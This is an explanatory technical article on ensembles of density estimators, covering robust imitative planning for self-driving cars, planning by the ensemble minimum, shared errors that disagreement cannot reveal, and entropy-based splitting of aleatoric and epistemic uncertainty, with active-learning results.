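# Ensembles of density estimators for measuring epistemic uncertainty and planning by the ensemble minimum

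## The idea and the terms it needs

A density estimator is a model that learns from examples how likely different outcomes are and can then score any new outcome. An ensemble is a group of such models, called members, trained separately on the same data for the same task. When the members' scores for an outcome differ widely, researchers take this as a sign that the data did not settle how likely that outcome is. If a machine has to act anyway, they can program it to take the action whose lowest score across the members is highest. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) applied both ideas to self-driving cars under the name robust imitative planning (RIP).

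Filos and colleagues wanted to fix a problem that arises with a single model. Suppose a model learns from recordings of good drivers, and a planner then uses it to score possible paths by how likely an expert would be to drive them. A path into a wall gets a very low score on streets like the recorded ones, but it might not on a street unlike any of them. Filos and colleagues illustrate this with three models and three candidate paths, where two of the models give their top scores to different paths that end in catastrophe.

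That is a drawing and not a measurement, but they also ran tests in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Two strong methods of the time, after training in a simulated town called Town01, had succeeded almost every time in a second town, Town02. On roundabouts, which were missing from the training data, the same two methods reached the destination without an infraction in 20% and 8% of trials. (Elsewhere the same paper puts both at "almost 0%", which its own results table does not bear out.)

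### Scores, training and planning

For a continuous quantity such as a car's position, the probability of any one exact value is zero. A model therefore assigns a density to each value, and the area under the density curve between two values is the probability that the quantity lies between them. A bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre has a density of about 0.40 per metre at its centre and 0.0044 per metre three metres away. If the standard deviation is ten centimetres instead, the density at the centre is about 4 per metre, which is possible because a density is not a probability and can exceed one.

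In driving, the outcome is a plan y, a list of future positions, and the model scores it given a scene x. The notation is q(y|x): the density of plan y in scene x. In the system RIP builds on, a plan has 40 positions covering four seconds, and the scene consists of a laser scan of the surroundings, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light. The model builds up the density of the whole plan step by step, multiplying together the density of each position given the scene and the positions before it. Multiplying 40 such numbers is unwieldy, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

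log q(y|x) = log q(s₁|x) + log q(s₂|s₁, x) + … + log q(s_T|s₁, …, s_{T−1}, x)

This sum is the plan's log-likelihood. If the prediction at each step is a bell curve, a position three standard deviations from the centre lowers the sum by 4.5 compared with a position at the centre, so a few steps far from their predicted centres are enough to give the whole plan a low score.

Training by maximum likelihood means adjusting the model's parameters θ until the average log-likelihood of the recorded expert plans is as high as possible:

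θ̂ = arg max over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ log q(yᵢ|xᵢ; θ)

Density must add up to one over all plans, so raising it on the paths that experts drove lowers it elsewhere. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) also gives a theoretical reason to use this objective: the log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is highest when the model's distribution equals the true one. But that expectation is taken over scenes like those in the data. The objective sets no target for a scene far from all of them, so the network's output there is whatever its weights happen to produce.

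Learning behaviour from demonstrations goes by the name of imitation learning. In its plain form the model copies the expert's likely next move, and its operators have little say in where the car goes. The usual alternative is to plan with a hand-written reward function, which has to rule out every kind of bad driving in advance. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, proposed a way between the two. They trained one density estimator on 25 hours of simulated driving and left the destination out of it. At driving time their planner searches for the plan that maximises

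log q(y|x) + log p(G|y)

where the first term, the imitation prior, is the expert-likeness of the plan, and the second, the goal likelihood, is high when the plan leads to the goal G, for instance when it ends near a waypoint from a navigation system. A simple feedback controller then turns the chosen positions into steering, throttle and braking.

With other traffic on the road, one version of the planner succeeded in 92% of test drives in Town01 and 100% in Town02, where the best earlier method succeeded in 66%. The planner could also handle requirements that no expert had demonstrated. When Rhinehart and colleagues scattered simulated potholes over Town01 and added a penalty for hitting them, the number of potholes hit fell from 177 of 230 to 10, though one of the ten drives now failed. When they placed the waypoints on the wrong side of the road, the car still mostly kept to the correct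 side, because the imitation prior outweighed the misplaced waypoints.

That last result also shows how much planning depends on the prior q. Since the prior can override a bad goal, it can also override a good one when the prior itself is wrong. This can happen under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. OATML (2020), the Oxford group behind RIP, gives an example in its post about the method. A system trained in Pittsburgh and Los Angeles should also be safe in New York, where the streets and drivers are different. Human drivers don't have to relearn driving for each city, but a trained network is not guaranteed to drive safely in a new one.

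### Chance and ignorance

A model can be unsure for two different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give fifty-fifty odds in both cases, but a dictionary could settle only the question about the word. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means that it comes from randomness in the data and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means that it comes from not knowing which model is right and more information can reduce it.

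At a junction where half the recorded drivers turned left and half turned right, a good model splits its density between the two turns. This split reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the outcomes themselves, not a gap in the model's knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, notes that exact knowledge of the distribution p(y|x) leaves no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes remain possible. But a single model can produce the same even split at a junction it has learned nothing about, and the distribution alone does not show how well the data support it. An ensemble is meant to provide this information, since models that fit the same data may still differ where the data do not constrain them.

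Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on which data is added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two kinds of input, 0 and 1. Every training example comes from input 0, where the answer is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the answer equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything at input 0. A million more examples from input 0 would reveal nothing about the hidden bit, but a single example from input 1 would reveal it. The case is artificial, but the lesson applies fairly naturally to driving, where more hours in a town without roundabouts may do very little to reduce uncertainty about roundabouts.

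Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the terms, finds that some define it as disagreement among models, others by how many plausible models remain, and others by how well the training data support a prediction. For an ensemble planner, it is safest to treat disagreement as a measured quantity that may indicate ignorance.

### Is the scene familiar, or is the plan expert-like?

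The word "density" hides a second confusion. A model of p(x) assigns a density to the input itself. Its subject is how common such a scene is in the training data, and plans do not come into it. A model of q(y|x) takes the scene as given and spreads density over what an expert might do there. The two connect through the definition of conditional probability,

p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x)

and the division matters. It rescales the density over plans so that it adds up to one in every scene, whether the scene is an everyday street or something the training data never contained. Information about how rare the scene is drops out.

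A low q(y|x) does not by itself show that x is unfamiliar. The plan may simply be bad. Driving through a red light rightly gets a low score even at a junction that appears a thousand times in the data. Less obviously, the expert may have many good options. Suppose the expert's sideways position in four seconds' time is uniformly distributed over a one-metre range on a narrow lane and over a ten-metre range in an empty car park. The density is 1 per metre on the lane and 0.1 per metre in the car park. Every sensible plan in the car park therefore scores 2.3 lower in log-likelihood than one on the lane, even if half the training data came from car parks.

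The opposite mistake is also possible, and it is more dangerous. In an unfamiliar scene, a network can output a narrow bell curve around a wrong path, which then gets an excellent score. Filos and colleagues found that a single model's negative log-likelihood, recorded four seconds before a crash, did not serve as a warning.

A model of p(x) estimates how familiar the scene x is, which is the relevant quantity for a warning, but it cannot rank plans because it does not include the plan y. RIP learns only models of q(y|x) and estimates the scene's familiarity indirectly, from the spread of the models' scores for the same plan.

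### Where the method comes from and how it works

The cautious rule appears in a general framework for decisions under uncertainty that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1939. One of his solutions was to minimise the maximum risk, which means choosing the decision whose greatest expected loss, across all possible states of the world, is smallest. Schneeweiss (2005) notes in *Abraham Wald* that the 1939 paper already contained the main concepts of later decision theory, though not always under their present names. Historians disagree about how much John von Neumann's 1928 work on games influenced the rule, according to the entry *Abraham Wald* in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008).

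The other ingredient, the deep ensemble, came from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who wanted an alternative to Bayesian neural networks that needed less computation. A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over its parameters, which takes a lot of computation even to approximate. They instead trained several ordinary networks (five by default) from different random starting points and averaged the predicted distributions. One aim was to get higher uncertainty on data unlike the training set. The averaging was not pessimistic, and they did not use the ensemble for planning.

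RIP puts an ensemble of this sort in place of the one model in a deep imitative model, and takes Wald's rule as one way to combine the members. It begins with training: K density estimators each learn q(y|x) from expert driving by maximum likelihood. In a new scene, the system evaluates a plan under all K members and takes the variance of their log-likelihoods as its measure of disagreement. To choose a plan, it reduces the K scores to one by an aggregate and searches for the plan with the best result. The most cautious aggregate that Filos and colleagues propose is the ensemble minimum, which they call the worst-case model. Leaving out the goal term, the choice is

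y* = arg max over y of min over k of log q(y|x; θₖ)

Some invented numbers show what this does at a roundabout that none of the members has learned about.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Ensemble minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut straight across the island | −2 | −30 | −12 | −30 |
| Leave the road on the outside | −25 | −1 | −14 | −25 |
| Follow the curve | −6 | −7 | −5 | −7 |

A planner with only member 1 would drive across the island, and one with only member 2 would leave the road. Neither of these members scores following the curve highest, but no member gives it a very low score, so it has the highest minimum. The variance of the members' scores is about 134 for cutting across the island and less than 1 for following the curve. A warning system that checks only the plan the car is about to drive could therefore give no warning here, because planning by the minimum has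 already selected a plan on which the members roughly agree.

The method makes two claims. The first is that disagreement, measured here as the variance of the members' log-likelihoods, detects unfamiliar states. The second is that choosing by the minimum produces better actions in those states than trusting one model. The claims need separate tests because the variance can correctly flag a scene where every available plan is poor, and a cautious choice can turn out well when nothing is flagged. Both claims depend on the members making different mistakes. If all three had given the island a −2, the variance would have been zero and choosing by the minimum would have sent the car across it. Young doubts that one can count on such differences, and proves that for two idealised kinds of training, the spread among members reflects the training procedure and not the true epistemic uncertainty.

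## How the ensemble is trained and why its members disagree

Each member of RIP's ensemble is a recurrent network, which means that it works through a sequence step by step and carries a summary of the earlier steps forward. At every step it outputs a mean μ for the next position and a covariance matrix Σ, which sets the width and tilt of a bell curve around that mean. For Filos and colleagues, the plan's density is therefore a product of bell curves:

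q(y|x; θ) = ∏ₜ N(sₜ; μₜ, Σₜ)

Here N(s; μ, Σ) is the height at s of a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. Both μₜ and Σₜ depend on the scene x and on the positions before step t. Such a model is called autoregressive.

The model can represent a junction where some drivers turn left and others turn right, even though it uses a bell curve with a single peak at each step, because the mean of each curve depends on the earlier positions. In a simplified plan with two steps, suppose the car's sideways position after the first step follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the car is slightly to the left, the network predicts a position three metres to the left for the second step, and if it is slightly to the right, three metres to the right. With a standard deviation of half a metre around each prediction, the final positions form two separate clusters.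 Going straight on is six standard deviations from either prediction, so its log-likelihood is 18 lower than that of a turn. A single bell curve fitted directly to the final positions would have its peak at zero, between the two roads.

This works only if an early position reveals the later choice. When the outcome is a single number, there is no earlier step to depend on. In *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling*, Berry and Meger (2023) tested several methods on such a number, whose true distribution had two peaks. Only methods based on normalizing flows reproduced both peaks. None of the methods that output bell curves did, even as an ensemble.

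### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow begins with a random variable b that has a simple density p_B, usually a bell curve, and passes it through an invertible function g to get the outcome y = g(b). To score an outcome, the model runs the function backwards and corrects for stretching:

p(y) = p_B(g⁻¹(y)) · |det J(y)|

J(y) is the matrix of derivatives of g⁻¹ at y, and its determinant measures how much g⁻¹ expands or shrinks a small volume around y. If g simply doubles every number, for example, it spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density at zero falls from 0.40 to 0.20. A more complicated g stretches some regions and squeezes others, which can turn one peak into several. For planning, g also depends on the scene, and training maximises

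log q(y|x) = log p_B(g⁻¹(y; x)) + log |det J(y; x)|

Flows usually chain several invertible functions, and their log-determinants add up. RIP's model is a simple flow because it can generate a plan by drawing standard bell-curve noise for each step, scaling it by the predicted width and adding the predicted mean. Filos and colleagues knew of more flexible flows but found the chained bell curves sufficient for driving.

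### From one model to several

Filos and colleagues train each member of the ensemble on its own bootstrap sample, which consists of N examples drawn at random with replacement from the N in the dataset. When the dataset is large, each sample contains about 63% of the original examples, some of them more than once. They also draw random starting values for the network's parameters separately for each member.

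A bootstrap sample can vary only what the dataset contains. If nobody recorded a roundabout, then no member trains on one.

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), which tests uncertainty methods on models of turbulent flow, notes that training, storage and run-time computation all grow in proportion to the number of ensemble members. An operator must either fit all the networks into the memory of one graphics processor or spread them over several. The run-time computation matters throughout driving, because every member must score each candidate plan. Training schedules that raise and lower the learning rate in cycles can produce members more quickly, but those members tend to be more alike.

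Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less compute than training several networks separately. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If it is left on after training, each random selection, or mask, gives a slightly different network, so one set of weights can serve as an ensemble. Filos and colleagues also tried this, though they present RIP mainly with separately trained members. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, so any practical estimate uses a small random sample of them. Berry and Meger blame this for the unstable uncertainty estimates that Monte Carlo dropout gave on most of their tasks.

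Ensemble members can share the same underlying weights, with each member keeping one fixed mask throughout training and use. This needs less memory and computation than separate networks. In a flow, where a function g transforms a simple starting density, either each member has its own g and all start from the same density, or all share g and each has its own starting density. Berry and Meger (2023), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, chose to share g, partly because this makes the ensemble's entropy easier to estimate. Sharing weights is risky because an error in the shared part affects every member.

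### Are the members samples from a posterior?

In Bayesian statistics, a person starts with a prior distribution p(θ) over possible parameters and updates it with the data D:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

The result, called the posterior, gives high probability to parameters that were plausible beforehand and also fit the data. Because the exact posterior can't feasibly be computed for a large network, Filos and colleagues treat their K trained members as a simple approximation to it. Under this interpretation, the variance of the members' scores estimates how uncertain one should be about a plan's true score after seeing the data, and the ensemble minimum is the plan's lowest score among the models that the data still allow.

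But maximum likelihood training finds the best-fitting parameters rather than sampling plausible ones. Suppose someone estimates an average from 100 measurements with a known standard deviation of 1. The likelihood has a single peak at the sample mean, so training ends there from every starting point, and an ensemble built from random starts alone has no spread. The posterior, with a flat prior, has a standard deviation of 0.1. Bootstrapping fixes the problem in this case, because the means of the bootstrap samples also have a standard deviation of about 0.1. With a neural network, many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well, so random starts do lead to different networks, but nothing ensures that training reaches each solution in proportion to its posterior probability.

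*Position* distinguishes procedural uncertainty, which comes from randomness in training such as the initialization, from data uncertainty, which comes from having collected this dataset rather than another of the same size. *Position* argues that existing estimates capture one or the other, but never both in full. RIP's training procedure at least varies both sources.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether ensemble members behave like samples from the posterior. They measured the variance among members in thirteen ensembles of image classifiers, on familiar test images and on shifted ones, such as blurred photographs or photographs from another collection. As expected, the variance was higher on the shifted images. But when they compared only images on which the individual members were, on average, equally unsure, the variance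 on familiar and shifted images differed by a few percentage points at most. Exact Bayesian inference, in a case simple enough to compute, still gave a higher variance on shifted data after the same kind of adjustment. They conclude that one should not regard the members as true samples from the posterior.

Despite this finding, ensemble disagreement could still serve as a warning on unfamiliar images, because it did rise there, although it rose together with something a single classifier already provides. Driving models may differ, since a single model's score gave no useful warning of crashes in the tests by Filos and colleagues. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) avoids the dispute by defining the distribution over models as whatever the training procedure produces from different random starts. Under this definition, disagreement measures only how much the prediction would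 change if someone trained the network again.

### The error that members share

Maximum likelihood training makes the members agree on examples like the training data, because it fits them all to the same recorded behaviour. On other examples their outputs can differ, but the training objective doesn't encourage this. Each network's output in an unfamiliar scene depends on its random initialization, its architecture, its training method and what it learned from familiar scenes. The members have different random initializations and bootstrap samples, but they share the other factors.

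Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) show this with a small experiment in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* They placed 100 points in a row, gave the correct values at a few of them, and trained ensembles to fill in the rest. All the networks fitted the given values perfectly. Between those points, the members of an ensemble of ordinary networks disagreed widely. Members disagreed much less when they were graph neural networks, which compute each point's value by combining information from its neighbours, and hardly at all when a deeper version was used.

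Vieira and colleagues also prove a bound that explains the result. If the members fit the given points exactly, the variance among them, summed over all points, is at most

(ρ − E_min) / λ

where ρ is the average roughness of a member's predictions (the sum of squared differences between neighbours), E_min is the least roughness with which any function could fit the given values, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to the given ones. Only roughness beyond the necessary minimum leaves room for disagreement. If an architecture favours smooth predictions, its members will agree in the gaps whether or not the smooth answer is right. RIP's recurrent network is not a graph network and the bound does not cover it, but agreement can clearly come from a habit of the architecture as well as from evidence.

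The consequences for an ensemble follow from a little algebra. Let L* be the true log-density of a plan under the expert's behaviour, and write member k's score as

Lₖ = L* + c + eₖ

where c is an error common to all members and eₖ is the member's own. Assume that both average zero over many scenes, that they are uncorrelated with each other, and that different members' own errors are uncorrelated too. Let s² be the variance of a member's total error, c + eₖ, and r the correlation between the total errors of two members. The covariance between two members' errors is then the variance of c, so

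Var(c) = r s² and Var(eₖ) = (1 − r) s²

Now compare two members. In the difference Lⱼ − Lₖ, both L* and c cancel, which leaves eⱼ − eₖ. The variance across members therefore has an expected value of (1 − r) s², and the shared part r s² does not appear in it at all. The mean of K members has an error variance of r s² + (1 − r) s²/K, so adding members shrinks only their own errors. With s = 10 this gives:

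| Correlation r | Visible standard deviation | Shared, invisible standard deviation | Typical error of the mean of five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

At r = 0.9, someone looking at the ensemble would see a standard deviation of about 3.2 and miss one of about 9.5. These are logarithms, so an error of 9.5 means that every member overstates or understates the plan's density by a factor of about 13,000. Taking the minimum does not help with this part either, since

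min over k of Lₖ = L* + c + min over k of eₖ

For five members with normally distributed errors, the last term lowers the score by about 3.7 on average, which is too little to offset a typical shared error in the plan's favour.

The ensemble's outputs are not enough to determine r either. A visible standard deviation of 3.2 is consistent with s = 3.2 and r = 0, with s = 10 and r = 0.9, and with s = 32 and r = 0.99. Telling these apart requires knowing the true answer in some cases, and in an unfamiliar scene the true answer is not available. In this model the visible spread is at best a lower bound on the error.

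Shared errors can also occur in the middle of the training data. *Position* gives the example of an artificial curve that oscillates quickly on the left and slowly on the right. There is almost no noise on the left, but regularisation, the part of training that discourages overly complicated functions, kept the members of a deep ensemble from following the oscillations. They all missed the curve in the same way, so their disagreement stayed low. Each member also estimated the noise in the data, and these estimates included the misfit.

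*Can we trust our models?* (2026) partly answers this. It proves that even a well-calibrated model of this type cannot express bias through the spread of its predictions, but argues that one can still trust the spread locally if calibration holds. This seems right for scenes where someone can check the calibration against known outcomes, but a planner on a kind of road that nobody recorded has no such outcomes.

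### How independent trained members are

The experiments on this point do not measure r directly. Most of them measure how much members disagree. Disagreement can fall harmlessly because the members have become more accurate, which makes s smaller, but it can also fall because their mistakes have become more similar, which makes r larger and is a problem.

Kirsch studied what happens as models grow, starting with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. As each inner ensemble averages the predictions of more networks, the averages approach the same distribution and their disagreement goes to zero. To demonstrate this, he took 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and regrouped them, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Larger groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the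 training set. The AUROC, the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, also fell. The drop was modest, but Kirsch considered it large enough to make the difference between a leading method and a basic one.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a very wide network behaves like an ensemble inside, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. Consistent with this, ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits disagreed less as he widened the networks, although accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing, where better knowledge cannot be the explanation. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits still rose slightly, and the ranking between them survived. For a planner, this would mean that an alarm with a threshold chosen for a small network could fail to trigger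 with a larger one, even if the larger one ranked scenes just as well. Kirsch does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and he notes that an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath found a significant decline in detection for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

*Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) also found that an ensemble's diversity collapsed during training. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) cites earlier findings that members become less diverse as networks get larger, and adds that an ensemble generally becomes less useful for measuring uncertainty as its members get better at prediction.

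The most thorough negative result comes from Vieira and colleagues, who tested ensembles of graph neural networks on eight datasets. Earlier studies of image recognition had found that an ensemble gives about 20% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network does. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for predicting numbers. Most of this gain came from slightly better average predictions, and little from better estimates of uncertainty. Increasing the ensembles from five members to ten changed almost nothing. When the researchers deliberately shifted the data, errors grew but the gain stayed below 3%.

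One of their datasets consists of traffic speeds on a road network. They scored each method by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A trivial method that predicts the same bell curve everywhere scored 1.37. A single graph network scored 2.51 because it was overconfident, and an ensemble of five scored 2.39, far worse than the trivial method. A Bayesian version of the network, which samples weights around one solution, scored 1.32, so the type of network alone does not explain the ensemble's poor score.

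When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several ensemble members into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member, which suggests that the members' weights were different. Yet the members had learned nearly the same function. Comparing their parameters therefore does not show whether they are independent. That requires comparing their predictions, preferably on the kind of scene where a warning matters.

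This evidence comes from image classifiers and graph networks, varies a good deal between them, and doesn't give a value of r for driving models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of methods, still regards full deep ensembles and their extensions as the standard for quality. It lists as an open question whether anyone can counteract the collapse in large models without the prohibitive computing resources that full ensembles require.

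### Making members differ

If members are too similar, one way to make them differ more is to give each a randomised prior, a second network with fixed random weights whose output is added to that of the trainable network. Training cancels the fixed network's output near the data, but some of it can remain elsewhere, and what remains differs from member to member.

In the algebra above, this increases the members' own errors eₖ and leaves the shared error c unchanged. In the example with s = 10 and r = 0.9, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 9 to each score raises the visible standard deviation from 3.2 to 9.5 and lowers the correlation to about 0.5. The shared error is still 9.5, so the warning is now about the right size. But it comes in the right scenes only if the added variation is large where the shared error is large, and the designer has to arrange that without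 knowing which scenes those are.

Repulsion instead changes the training objective to penalise members that make the same predictions. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* proposes a version that uses gradient information to keep the members' functions distinct. Repulsion has a similar difficulty, since two members can satisfy the penalty by being wrong in different ways. A strong penalty may also push a member away from a correct answer.

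Kirsch's own remedy shows that more disagreement need not mean better detection. From a single wide network trained on digits, he extracted ten smaller networks by choosing masks that fitted the training data but differed as much as possible. The ten disagreed nearly as much as a separately trained ensemble of networks of the same width, but the entropy of their predictions was worse at separating digits from clothing than that of the original wide network. He also split large pretrained image models into parts by removing a step that averages over regions of the image. For one family of models, the largest set of parts gave uncertainty scores that tracked accuracy better than the original model's, though the probabilities from the parts were less reliable. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising".

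Mixing architectures may not remove much of the error that ensemble members share, because models with different designs still seem to make many of the same mistakes after training on the same images. Abe and colleagues tested mixed ensembles using 137 models trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They grouped the models by accuracy and combined four at random from each group, so that the members were about equally accurate but often differed in design. On shifted images, these ensembles did no better than their performance on familiar images would predict, and the same was true of ordinary ensembles and single models. The test measured the quality of predictions, so it does not rule out that a mixed ensemble gives better warnings.

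An ensemble can also rely less on disagreement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* suggests building a small ensemble from distance-aware networks, which are designed to become less certain as an input moves away from the training data. The uncertainty of such a network can be high even when all the members give the same answer. The network needs a distance measure that places a roundabout far from an ordinary junction but keeps a familiar street close when the weather changes. If every member uses the same poor measure, they will again share the same error.

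## Separating randomness in the data from ignorance in the model

Each member's density has a width of its own, and different members can also place their densities in different positions. A standard calculation separates these two contributions. It uses entropy, which for a density p is

H(p) = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy

The entropy of a density p is the average of −log p(y) over outcomes y drawn from p, so it is high when the density is spread out. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has an entropy of about 1.42 + log σ nats.

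For an ensemble, write qₖ for member k's density and q̄ for the average of all K densities. Then

H(q̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(qₖ) + I

The entropy of the averaged density is the total uncertainty. The members' average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, I, is the epistemic part. It is also called mutual information, because it equals the average amount that someone would learn from an outcome about which member produced it. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual reason for calling the members' entropy aleatoric. Once a model is fixed, there is no uncertainty about which model to use, so any remaining entropy must come from the outcome. Since nobody knows which model is right, the calculation averages this entropy over all of them.

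Suppose the outcome is a car's sideways position in metres, and every member outputs N(0, 2²), a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2. The averaged density is the same bell curve, so the total uncertainty is 2.11 nats, all of it aleatoric, and the epistemic part, I, is zero. Now suppose the ensemble has two members, which output N(−3, 0.5²) and N(3, 0.5²). Each has an entropy of 0.73 nats. Their average has two narrow peaks and an entropy of about 1.42 nats, so I is about 0.69 nats. The second ensemble has less total uncertainty but more epistemic uncertainty, so an alarm based on the total would rank the two scenes in the wrong order.

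The 0.69 is log 2, the maximum for two members. For K members the maximum is log K, or 1.61 nats for five. Moving the two peaks from 3 metres to 300 metres either side of zero would not change I, because a single outcome already identifies the member. Mutual information therefore depends on how easily one can tell the members apart, and beyond a certain point, moving their predictions further apart does not increase it.

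The entropies depend on the unit of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres raises the total entropy in the first example from 2.11 to 6.72 nats. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres has a negative entropy, −0.19 nats, if the unit is the metre. A change of unit adds the same amount to the total entropy and to the members' average entropy, so the difference between them, I, stays the same.

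### Computing the parts for flows

The entropy of an average q̄ of several continuous densities usually has no formula. The general solution is to estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which repeatedly picks a member at random, draws an outcome y from it, and averages −log q̄(y) over many draws. The same procedure applied to a single member, with that member's density in place of q̄, estimates its entropy. Berry and Meger used 5,000 draws per input for flow ensembles in which every member had its own function g. They found that the sampling error grows with the number of output dimensions.

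Their alternative design, in which the members share g and differ only in the starting bell curve, needs less sampling. The entropy of a bell curve with covariance Σₖ in any number of dimensions is ½ log det(2πeΣₖ), so the aleatoric part for the starting densities requires no draws. The formula printed in the paper omits the e, which shifts every epistemic estimate by the same constant but doesn't change their ranking. Berry and Meger prove that mutual information is the same before and after g. The entropies change, but g adds the same average stretching term to the total and to the aleatoric part, so the epistemic part can be computed entirely on the bell curves. Computing it this way, with 1,000 draws per input instead of 5,000, saved 44 to 161 seconds in each round of choosing new training data.

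The total still required sampling, which Berry and Meger later replaced with pairwise-distance estimators. These need only a distance D between each pair of members:

Î = −(1/K) Σᵢ log [ (1/K) Σⱼ exp(−D(qᵢ, qⱼ)) ]

Î is zero if all the distances are zero, and log K if the members are all infinitely far apart. Berry and Meger used two distances that have simple formulas for Gaussians. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, ∫ qᵢ log(qᵢ/qⱼ) dy, makes Î an upper bound on the mutual information. The Bhattacharyya distance, −log ∫ √(qᵢqⱼ) dy, makes it a lower bound.

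For the peaks at −3 and 3, both bounds are 0.69 nats to two decimal places. The bounds are looser when the members overlap. With peaks at −0.5 and 0.5 and the same standard deviation of 0.5, the KL divergence is 2 and the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.5. The upper bound is then 0.57 nats and the lower bound is 0.22 nats, while the true value is about 0.34 nats. The number of pairs grows with the square of the ensemble size, but five members need only 20 KL divergences or 10 Bhattacharyya distances.

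### Testing the epistemic part by choosing data

If the epistemic part reflects uncertainty that more data can reduce, it should help decide which data to collect. Active learning uses this idea: an algorithm repeatedly picks inputs, obtains their outcomes and retrains. Berry and Meger used active learning to test their flow ensembles on five problems. Two had one number as input and one as output. The other three involved predicting the next state of a canoe near a waterfall (a standard test called Wet Chicken), a pendulum and a one-legged robot called Hopper.

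Every ensemble had five members and began with 100 or 200 examples. In each round the algorithm sampled 1,000 new inputs and kept the ten with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Berry and Meger then estimated the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's at 50 test inputs; a lower divergence is better. For the three physical systems, the training data came from random actions and the test data from a trained controller. The table gives averages over ten repetitions after 100 rounds.

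| Problem | Ensemble of bell-curve networks | Single flow | Flow ensemble with shared g |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, noise of varying width | 1.45 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| One number, two peaks | 1.51 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Wet Chicken | 7.55 | 8.06 | 5.93 |
| Pendulum | 26.04 | 23.90 | 21.93 |
| Hopper | 118.40 | 119.97 | 108.71 |

The flow ensemble did best of the three everywhere, but the comparison doesn't separate its two advantages. Flows can represent shapes that bell curves cannot, so they would probably fit better even with randomly chosen data. The single flow could represent the same shapes, but it had no members to compare, so it chose its inputs by total entropy.

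A cleaner test used the same flow ensemble throughout and changed only the rule for picking inputs. On the problem with two peaks, picking by epistemic uncertainty worked best. Picking by aleatoric or total uncertainty was worse than picking at random, because a rule that favors noise keeps picking inputs from the same noisy region. This is good evidence that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful for gathering data, although it comes from one small problem.

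Berry and Meger used the pairwise estimators to extend the tests to larger robots, and measured the root-mean-square prediction error. On Hopper, which has 11 output dimensions, the final error was 0.30 for the KL version, 0.29 for the Bhattacharyya version, 0.32 for Monte Carlo and 0.97 for random choice. With more samples on Hopper, Monte Carlo matched the pairwise estimators but did not beat them. On Ant, a four-legged robot, neither pairwise version beat random choice.

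The largest gain was on Humanoid, which has 257 output dimensions. The pairwise estimators reached errors of about 3.4, compared with 6.6 for random choice and 10.7 for Monte Carlo. But the pairwise methods screened 10,000 candidate inputs in each round, while Monte Carlo screened only 100 because sampling took too much computation. The result therefore shows what the methods can achieve with limited computing time, not whether the pairwise formula gives a more accurate value for any one input. Four other active learning methods also screened 10,000 candidates but did worse than random choice.

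Berry and Meger found that the bias in their estimators did not change the ranking of inputs. A correct ranking is enough for active learning, but not for an alarm with a fixed threshold.

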